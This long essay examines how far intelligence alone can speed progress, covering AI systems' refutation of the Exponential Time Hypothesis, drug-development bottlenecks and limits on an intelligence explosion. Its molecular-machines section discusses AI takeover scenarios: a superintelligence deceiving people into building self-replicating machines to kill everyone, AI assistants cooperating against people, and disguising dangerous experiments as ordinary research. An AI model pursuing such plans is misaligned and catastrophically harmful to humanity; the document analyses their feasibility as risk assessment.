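In October 2026, AI systems disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the most widely used assumptions about hard problems. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether any setting of n on/off switches obeys every rule on a list. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting obeys it if at least one of those switches is in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, about 10^30 for 100 switches. The hypothesis holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so a better algorithm could reduce the exponent, but not below cn.

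Nobody had proved this hypothesis, but researchers used it to show that many other problems were hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives examples in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on his blog Computational Complexity. For instance, if the hypothesis were true, the simplest way to search a network for k points that are all linked to one another would be essentially the best.

OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT, and even counts the solutions, in a time that is roughly

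2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant that OpenAI's paper doesn't state. The factor log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every fixed c. Anthropic reached the same conclusion independently. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives the history: an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens (pieces of text) with no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and other researchers soon posted simpler versions.

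*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small puzzle that has three switches and two rules: switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because both rules involve switch 2, one cannot count the solutions to each separately and multiply. That shortcut works when rules have no switch in common, and it saves an enormous amount of work in large puzzles.

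The method introduces a dial, T. Wherever the second rule refers to switch 2, it now refers to a blend, (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3. Each rule has a score, which is 1 for a setting that obeys it and 0 for one that doesn't, or something in between when the dial is partly turned. Multiplying the two scores and adding up over all eight settings gives

5 − 2T

At T = 0 the puzzle is unchanged, so the sum is the true count. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts with 3 and 1 solutions, giving 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm calculates the line's value and slope at T = 1, where this is easy, and follows the line back to T = 0 to get 5. Larger puzzles give curves instead of straight lines and never split perfectly. Most of the proof shows that the extra work this creates stays small enough.

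The result has no practical use so far. With C equal to 3, for example, a puzzle would need about 10^126 switches before OpenAI's general formula gave a time shorter than 2^n. OpenAI's best bound is for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch. Dias and Lima traced the constants through its proof and found that it guarantees an improvement only once the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the algorithm just tries every setting for any puzzle that would fit in a computer's memory.

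The result also doesn't make 3-SAT easy in theory. A polynomial algorithm would take about 2^(c log n) steps, and the new exponent is far larger than c log n. Whether a polynomial algorithm exists is the P versus NP problem, which remains open. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT takes too many extra variables.

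A weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, may replace the old one. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it is still plausible. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and show that researchers can use it to derive lower bounds in much the usual way.

So for 27 years, experts built on a limit whose only basis was that nobody had found a way past it. There is no better evidence that the errors of LDA and GW are close to the smallest possible for the amount of computation they use. But the discovery gave nobody any new practical power. Branwen lists ways around a hard problem roughly from least to most useful in practice, and the first is that a widely believed conjecture might be false.

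AI systems have also proved that some limits exist. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers had seen as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. It means that any formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications that calculates the permanent, a quantity defined for a table of numbers, must grow faster than any polynomial as the table gets larger. This limit applies to every future AI system that uses such circuits, however intelligent it is.

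### Designing molecular machines without experiments

titotal's real target was a scenario of Yudkowsky's, from *AGI Ruin*, in which a superintelligence kills everyone with molecular machines of its own design. It designs proteins that assemble themselves into a microscopic factory and gets unwitting people to make them. The factory builds more advanced machines, which copy themselves, spread around the world and strike everywhere at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, since he expects a superintelligence to think of something better. Engineers have discussed such machines for decades, but nobody has built one, and titotal says it is not known whether they are possible or would be useful.

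titotal's objection is that the plan works quickly and secretly only if the system can calculate every stage in advance. The test for each stage is whether the system could get it right within the first few tries, with almost no experiments. titotal describes the answers as guesses.

| Stage | Feasible on the first few tries? | titotal's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Get people to make the first parts without becoming suspicious | Yes | The system only has to pass for a human in brief exchanges |
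| Design proteins that form a working factory | Unlikely | It must predict how they interact with everything around them, as well as their shape |
| Have the factory build a better one | Not without mistakes | Mistakes would cost little here, so titotal grants this stage |
| Have the second factory make a weapon that works on everyone | Probably not | Human bodies vary too much |
| Strike everywhere in the world at once | Probably not | So do conditions around the world |

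titotal puts the chance that at least one stage is infeasible above 99%. If the three doubtful stages were independent, a one-in-five chance at each would be enough to justify that figure. But a breakthrough in simulating molecules would help with at least two of them, so they probably aren't independent.

Molecular machines move, which makes them much harder to simulate than a crystal at rest. Accurate simulations of moving atoms advance about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) per step, while a protein may take a millisecond to fold, or about 10^12 steps. At one minute per step, which is titotal's figure for an LDA calculation with 100 outer electrons, the simulation would take 1.9 million years. AlphaFold avoided this by predicting the final shape without simulating the motion.

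The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company supported titotal in the discussion that followed. Designers can use models that need much less computation for large, rigid parts that move slowly, but not for the chemical reactions that would make the first parts. According to the founder, low-computation simulations of those reactions gave precise predictions that failed in the laboratory because the simulations left out effects that mattered. Without experiments, a designer has no way to know which omitted effects matter.

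Some of the founder's claims went too far. The founder said that the most accurate methods, whose computing time grows as N^7, can handle nothing larger than helium, but Skala's training set contains hundreds of thousands of energies calculated to that accuracy for molecules much larger than helium. The founder also said that nobody could provably beat the N^3 and N^4 methods without losing accuracy somewhere important. When another participant asked for the proof, the founder gave examples of simulations that had failed. Those failures are evidence about present methods, just as the Exponential Time Hypothesis reflected the limits of present algorithms.

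The founder's practical point is harder to dismiss. Most proposed molecular machines depend mainly on dispersion forces, which Skala doesn't learn. There is also no archive of measured molecular machines for an AI system to learn from, comparable to the protein data AlphaFold used.

To isolate what thinking alone could do, another participant imagined 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers, with perfect memories and a billion years to think. They could use 10^30 computer operations, about 30,000 years' work for the largest supercomputer of the time, but run practically no experiments. The participant gave them perhaps a 40% chance of success. The founder gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

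The comparison is misleading, because nothing the team knows determines the number of fingers, whereas Schrödinger's equation does determine how a given set of atoms will behave. The exact calculation requires more computation than the team can do. It could develop approximations and check them against computationally demanding calculations on small groups of atoms, as Luise and colleagues did. It is uncertain how far such approximations would hold for larger structures that nobody has made, and a billion years of thought might or might not settle that.

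### Other plans, and plans with experiments

Showing that one plan fails doesn't show that they all do. titotal agrees, and doubts that a real AI system would choose this one. Some readers suggested routes that need far less new science. Governments at war might give AI systems control of weapons and the factories that make them. Or everyone might come to depend on AI assistants as able as the best human experts, and those assistants could then cooperate against people. The reader who proposed this pointed out that complexity theory can't rule out a machine as intelligent as the mathematician Terence Tao, since Tao exists.

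Another reader thought that judging a more intelligent opponent by the plans people can name was a mistake. A proof that a task is intractable holds only under its assumptions, and an attacker can look for a method that falls outside them. Attackers have broken encryption methods that were proven secure by exploiting features of real computers that the proofs ignored. Similarly, an AI system that couldn't guess titotal's password might find a bug in the lock.

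titotal's answer was to imagine someone claiming that a newly started AI could kill everyone within a minute using gamma rays. After a physicist proves this impossible, the person replies that the AI is much cleverer than either of them and would think of something else. No evidence could ever count against such a claim. titotal thinks that anyone who believes a workable plan exists should have to show it.

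The reader's warning is sound advice for people designing defences, who shouldn't assume they have thought of everything, but little evidence supports it as a forecast. People expect Magnus Carlsen to beat an amateur, even though they can't name his moves, because strong players have beaten weak ones many thousands of times, and there is no such record of superintelligences attempting to take over the world.

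titotal accepts the most direct reply, that a superintelligence could run experiments, but argues that this changes the danger. A plan that works by calculation alone might take days or weeks, leaving people almost no time to respond. A plan with experiments needs premises, equipment, staff and a cover story, and every test takes time and could go wrong or attract attention. titotal therefore suggests watching for such experiments to prevent a catastrophe. The founder expects molecular machines to take years of laboratory work, and says that no existing laboratory could easily begin.

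The purpose of such work may be easier to hide than the work itself, though. A company could openly develop molecular machines for medicine or manufacturing, with an AI system doing the design, and its experiments would look like ordinary research. Better calculations would also reduce the number of tests. If simulation narrows 1,000 designs to ten, the laboratory has to make and test only those ten, but each test takes as long as before.

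## Drug development: better designs and slow trials

Drug development shows what better design can achieve when testing stays slow, because a new medicine goes through laboratory tests and then years of trials in people. Researchers start by choosing a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, improve the molecule, and test it on cells and animals. Three phases of human trials follow. Phase I mainly checks safety and how the body absorbs and removes the drug, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. Phase III tries to confirm the benefit in a larger group, before a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve the drug.

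Drug development typically takes more than 12 years, according to the review *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*. The review reports success rates of 52% in Phase I, 28.9% in Phase II and 8.1% overall. These figures imply a success rate of about 54% for Phase III and approval combined.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Left out of 1,000 that enter trials |
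|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% | 520 |
| Phase II | 29% | 150 |
| Phase III and approval | 54% | 81 |

Other estimates are similar. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives an overall success rate of 7.9% and a median of 8.3 years for the human trials alone. The success rate for cancer drugs is below 5%, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Estimates of the average cost of an approved drug run from about $700 million to $2.6 billion, partly because analysts differ in how they count failures. About three-quarters of the money goes to candidates that fail, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*.

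### What faster design can save

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, limits what anyone can gain by speeding up one part of a process. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then for the whole process

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a drug takes 12 years, five of them before human trials, so that s = 5/12.

| Speed of the work before trials | Total time | Speed-up of the whole |
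|---|---|---|
| As now | 12 years | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 9.5 years | 1.3 |
| Ten times as fast | 7.5 years | 1.6 |
| Instant | 7 years | 1.7 |

Making design instant rather than ten times as fast saves only six more months. If the trials take 8.3 of the 12 years, instant design makes the whole process only 1.4 times as fast.

Drug companies have already made part of this saving. The British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner said they needed less than 12 months of exploratory research for DSP-1181, which in 2020 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. The industry average was about four and a half years. Cutting three and a half years from a 12-year process would make it about 1.4 times as fast. DSP-1181 didn't complete the process, because its developers dropped it in 2022.

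Trials can also be shortened. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* describes a shared trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that combines Phases II and III and takes 37 months for each drug. The two phases typically take 6.7 years when run one after the other. If the drug in the example saved those 3.6 years as well as all five years before trials, it would take 3.4 years, a 3.5-fold speed-up. Reorganising trials would therefore about double the speed-up from instant design alone.

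### Choosing better candidates

Amdahl's law limits how soon a particular drug can arrive, but not how many drugs arrive each year. At a success rate of 8.1%, about 12 candidates enter trials for every approval. A company that could tell in advance which candidates would succeed would get 12 times as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates, without shortening a single trial. The cost per approved drug would fall by a smaller factor, perhaps four, because most failures drop out before the largest trials. The success rate can't exceed 100%, but the industry is far below that limit.

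For decades, drug development seems to have needed better selection. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, ask why the cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even as the tools improved enormously. The cost doubled about every nine years, a trend people in the industry call Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the rapid improvement of computer chips) spelled backwards. Meanwhile, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

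Their explanation depends on predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of drug candidates matches the ranking from a more definitive measure, such as success in patients. They express it as a correlation, where 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly and 0 means it is useless. In their model, every candidate has a test score and a true value in patients, both normally distributed. A company advances only the candidates that score above a threshold, and screening more candidates lets it raise the threshold.

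The table applies this model to a case in which 1% of all candidates would work. It shows the chance that a candidate the company advances would work.

| Correlation between test and patients | Advancing the top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

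When a test with a correlation of 0.4 is used to pick the top 1 in 1,000 candidates, raising the correlation by 0.1 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many. With a very poor test, the same increase helps more than screening a hundred times as many. Extra screening helps a lot only when the test is already good. Scannell and Bosley think that most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 small or be unable to measure it.

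The predictive validity of laboratory disease models may have fallen over time. When a good model leads to good treatments for a disease, companies have less reason to work on that disease, so research moves to diseases with poor models. This is a hypothesis, but even a small fall in validity could cancel out large gains in screening.

The tests in their model include an experienced chemist's gut feeling, so a thinker who drew better conclusions from the same laboratory data would raise predictive validity. That ability is intelligence in the narrow sense, and according to the model, the improvement could be worth more than a vast increase in laboratory work. But the gain stops when the data contain no more information about patients. If mice don't get the human form of a disease, someone has to build a better laboratory model, and confirming that it is better requires results from patients,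 which arrive slowly.

### AI-discovered drugs in human trials

"AI-discovered" has no official definition. The term covers drugs for which AI chose the target and designed the molecule, as well as drugs for which it only sped up the screening. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that works with drug companies on AI, cites a figure from a 2026 cancer conference of 117 "AI-enabled" treatments that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. Looser definitions give totals above 170. By the end of July 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug.

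The most widely cited success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which examined companies built around AI. Their molecules passed Phase I 80 to 90% of the time. *Redefining drug discovery* reports the underlying count, 21 successes among the 24 molecules that had finished Phase I by the end of 2023, and gives the industry's past success rate as 40 to 65%. In Phase II, the AI companies' molecules succeeded about 40% of the time.

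It is unclear whether 40% is an improvement. Several reviews call it the historical average, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a comparison by the data firm PitchBook that puts the current industry average at 29%. PitchBook noted that the AI companies had completed only ten trials. Four successes in ten would give a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 74%, so the results are consistent with either a large improvement or none. If both AI rates held up and later success rates stayed the same, 19% of the drugs entering trials would reach approval instead of 8%.

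*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that the difference between the phases comes from what each one tests. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing safe molecules that behave well in the body. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that researchers may not yet understand. For example, BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 met its safety goal in a trial of 91 adults but missed its goals for reducing itch and inflammation. Critics doubt that the Phase I advantage is entirely due to AI, because many AI companies have chosen well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

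The drug closest to approval fits this pattern, if it counts as AI-discovered. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, blocks an enzyme called TYK2. In a head-to-head Phase III trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, versus 14% for Sotyktu, an existing pill. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). A Takeda executive told Dermatology Times that AI lets researchers design and screen far more compounds and find one that fits the enzyme closely. But Sotyktu blocks the same enzyme, so doctors already knew that the target mattered, and the remaining problem was to design a better molecule.

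### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a harder test, because the company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the work took roughly 18 months from discovering the target to choosing a molecule for preclinical development. A Phase I trial then tested the drug in 78 healthy volunteers.

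*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the next trial, an early Phase II study of 71 patients at 21 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned the patients to four roughly equal groups for 12 weeks, three on different dosing schedules and one on a placebo. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

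This result is encouraging but far from conclusive, since each group had only about 18 patients. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives a 95% confidence interval for the placebo group that runs from a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6. If the average for the highest dose was equally uncertain, the interval for the 119-millilitre difference between the two groups runs from about −17 to 254, which just includes zero. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, and the researchers called for longer and larger trials.

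Insilico registered a Phase III trial in July 2026, with about 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. The registry listed an estimated start date of 30 August, according to IntuitionLabs, so full results are unlikely before late 2027. Each patient's treatment will last about two-thirds as long as the AI-assisted discovery did, and recruiting patients and analysing the data will take additional time.

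### Testing many designs

Before human trials begin, a laboratory can make up for limited foresight by testing many designs at once. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The partner company Onava made 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, each meant to bind to one of five targets. Thirty-five of them (10.9%) did. Other, specialised models supplied the proteins' sequences and helped to choose which ones to make.

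The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments. To have a 90% chance of at least one design that binds, a laboratory needs 11 independent designs at a 19% success rate and 20 at 10.9%, so nearly halving the success rate adds only nine designs.

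Results differed widely between targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes for the five. If each target had an equal share of the designs, the success rate for the hardest was about 1.6%, and a 90% chance of at least one success would take nearly 150 designs. Changing a protein that already works is much easier. When the model redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 70% of the 182 new versions still bound.

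Binding to a target is only an early step towards a drug. Researchers must still find out whether the protein is stable, avoids binding to other things, has the right effect on the body and is safe. A laboratory can run hundreds of binding tests at once, and a failed design harms nobody. A failure in human trials may waste years of work and put patients at risk. The company Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug in August 2025 after it caused two deaths in a Phase I trial. Researchers therefore cannot easily make up for poor predictions by testing more designs in human trials, which take up most of the development time.

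### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put these limits at the centre of an optimistic forecast. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the gain from adding a little more of one input. Amodei proposes to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence: how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five factors that could limit the gain:

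- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Chaotic systems stay unpredictable even with far more computing power.
- **Human constraints.** These include trial regulations, laws and people's habits.
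- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these constraints over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. The human constraints also depend on the AI respecting them. Amodei assumes it doesn't want to break laws or harm people, but an AI that was willing to do so could ignore many of the rules that make trials slow.

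He forecasts that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI". Such AI would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the forecast depends on speed and numbers as well as intelligence. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

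Amodei bases this argument on how biology has advanced. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He concludes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

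Amodei also thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A trial needs about 390 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but only about 25 for an effect of 0.8. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. So a better drug design can speed up its own trial, which the simple use of Amdahl's law above ignores. But safety testing doesn't shrink in the same way. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Showing that a drug slows ageing would also take years, however well it worked.

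Critics have attacked the forecast as both too optimistic and too cautious. The computational scientist Peter Coveney argues in Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered* that finding candidates was never the main obstacle, and that AI has hardly changed how long trials take or how often they fail. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complains that Amodei gives no reason why AI would stay only slightly above the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei does say in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI but that factors other than intelligence will limit the effect, though he assumes this and doesn't try to prove it.

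Coveney is right about the record so far, but trial results lag years behind the technology. The companies in the conference count took a median of 6.5 years from founding to their first Phase I trial, so their results mostly reflect much older AI systems. No drug designed with the models of late 2026 could have reached Phase II yet. The period covered by Amodei's forecast has also barely begun, if it has begun at all, since he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

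The pace of drug approvals has not increased since the essay appeared. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, slightly fewer than the recent average of about 50 a year, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind that builds on AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not tested a drug in people by the end of July. Its chief executive had expected trials by the end of 2025. But more AI-designed drugs have reached Phase III, including an asthma antibody from Generate:Biomedicines in December 2025. If AI is learning to predict which targets matter, Phase II success rates should rise well before the number of approvals does.

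## AI research and the wider economy: when computing and physical work limit the gain

In drug development, a better molecule still has to go through a trial. Many other kinds of work also depend on something that thinking can't supply. Kording and Marinescu (2025), an AI researcher and an economist, build this dependence into a model of the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They wanted to explain why AI experts often expect explosive growth while economists expect much slower growth.

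Kording and Marinescu's model divides production into physical work and intelligence, which it defines as any task that a person or machine can do remotely. This is broader than the usual meaning, because running more copies of an AI system also adds to intelligence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical work, however much thought they take. AI is getting cheaper much faster than machinery. For example, the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. Kording and Marinescu therefore ask what happens when intelligence becomes abundant and physical capacity hardly changes.

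### How a ceiling arises

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another in production. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, output Y depends on physical capacity P and intelligence I like this:

Y = 1 / (0.5/P + 0.5/I)

If P stays at 1, output is 1 when I is 1, 1.33 when I is 2, and 1.82 when I is 10. More intelligence shrinks the term 0.5/I towards zero but leaves 0.5/P unchanged, so output never exceeds 2. The table gives the same calculation for other elasticities.

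| Elasticity | Output at I = 2 | I = 10 | I = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30 | none |

Returns still diminish at an elasticity of 2. An extra unit of intelligence adds about 0.5 to output at first and less later, but never less than 0.25, so output has no ceiling. The first doubling of intelligence has nearly the same effect in every row. It would therefore be hard to tell from early data on AI's economic effects where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

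Nobody has measured the elasticity between physical work and intelligence. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, a typical estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. The ceiling also depends on the weights. Their main simulation gives physical work a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, which puts the ceiling at about 11 times the starting output. They chose that weight to illustrate a pattern in wages and didn't estimate it from data. An economy that levelled off at 11 times its present size would be very different from today's, so even if the model is right, AI's effect need not be mild.

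The ceiling also assumes that physical capacity stays fixed. When I is 10, doubling intelligence again raises output by only 5%, from 1.82 to 1.90, but doubling physical capacity raises it by 83%, to 3.33. Anyone with plenty of intelligence would therefore use it to build more machines. If P and I grow together, output grows in proportion and has no ceiling. Kording and Marinescu recognise that robots might one day do most physical work, but reply that some tasks would still need people, because of cost or regulation, and that those tasks would become the scarce input. The mathematics would be the same, but the scarce part of the economy could be much smaller, and some of the scarcity would exist only because people enforced the regulations.

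However, building up capital takes time. Capital in the American economy grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate at which it doubles in about 21 years. Better designs and planning could shorten this, but new factories need materials, energy and the output of existing factories. The need for physical work is therefore more convincing as a limit on how fast output can grow than on how large it can eventually become.

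Kording and Marinescu's evidence for saturation is mixed. They cite the plateau in ability among Sweden's top earners, but the Finnish and Norwegian data contradict it. They also cite a study of gifted children that rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low, but this shows that IQ is an imperfect predictor, which is compatible with constant returns. Research productivity is better evidence. By one estimate, progress per researcher falls by 8 to 10% a year across the economy. These are clearly diminishing returns, but there is no visible ceiling, since progress has continued as the number of researchers has grown.

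### Computing for experiments

AI research involves little physical work, but researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing. If AI systems could do the work of researchers while the supply of computing stayed the same, they might produce ideas much faster than anyone could test them. Whether computing would limit research in this way matters for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still.

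Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research computing and researchers. The elasticity is 2, for example, if a company raises its computing per employee by 2% whenever computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages.

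The first version of the model, which counts raw computing, gives an elasticity of 2.58, so thinking could largely replace computing. The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its best models. Those models have grown so fast that each experiment has become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which makes no sense in the model because it is negative, but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

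According to Whitfill and Wu, if computing and thinking are substitutes, better AI researchers could set off an intelligence explosion without more computing, provided that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, ideas would have to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that even a fixed team of humans would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

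We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. The second version therefore has the same number of near-frontier experiments for every company in every year, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. When they measured the price of computing differently, the first version's elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but the elasticity fell below 1, which is the dividing line between substitutes and complements.

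Researchers may also find ways to run fewer large experiments. If a test that uses a thousandth of the computing reliably predicts the full-scale result, researchers can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing. An AI system that chose or interpreted small experiments better than people do would in effect increase the supply of computing. But AI systems that do research also use computing, which may leave less for their experiments.

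People can be the scarce input as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit for the case in which AI can do a share *a* of research tasks and only humans can do the rest. Even with unlimited computing, research capacity can't exceed the capacity of the human staff alone multiplied by

1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1. If the tasks can't replace one another at all (σ = 0), automating half of them at most doubles capacity, and automating 90% raises it at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.5, the limits are 4 and 100. They are higher because plentiful results from the automated tasks can partly make up for scarce results from the others. The last few tasks matter most in either case. With σ at 0.5, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit from 100 to 10,000.

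### The time each cycle takes

Even if no input is scarce, each round of improvement takes time, and a company has to finish one round before it can use the result in the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion leave it out. They treat improvement as continuous, which makes it easy to get a curve that reaches infinity by a certain date.

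An example from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how physical work can limit the gain. Suppose that AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and that the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed is infinite. But suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and test a new chip. After four years, speed has doubled only five times, so computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on they become 16 times faster every year, but their speed never becomes infinite.

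Ord proves that this holds generally. If there is a minimum time per round, growth can't reach infinity by any fixed date, no matter how much each round achieves. It can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Growth can reach infinity only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Ord thinks this very unlikely. A new way of making chips can take decades, and a better method of training takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but the gains would probably run out unless the model itself also improved.

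If an intelligence explosion happens, Ord expects it to speed up for a while as machines take over from people, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate until it reaches some limit. This rules out only the most extreme scenario. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year and could be dangerous enough. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report how long their cycles take.

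### What the companies have observed

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. The following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

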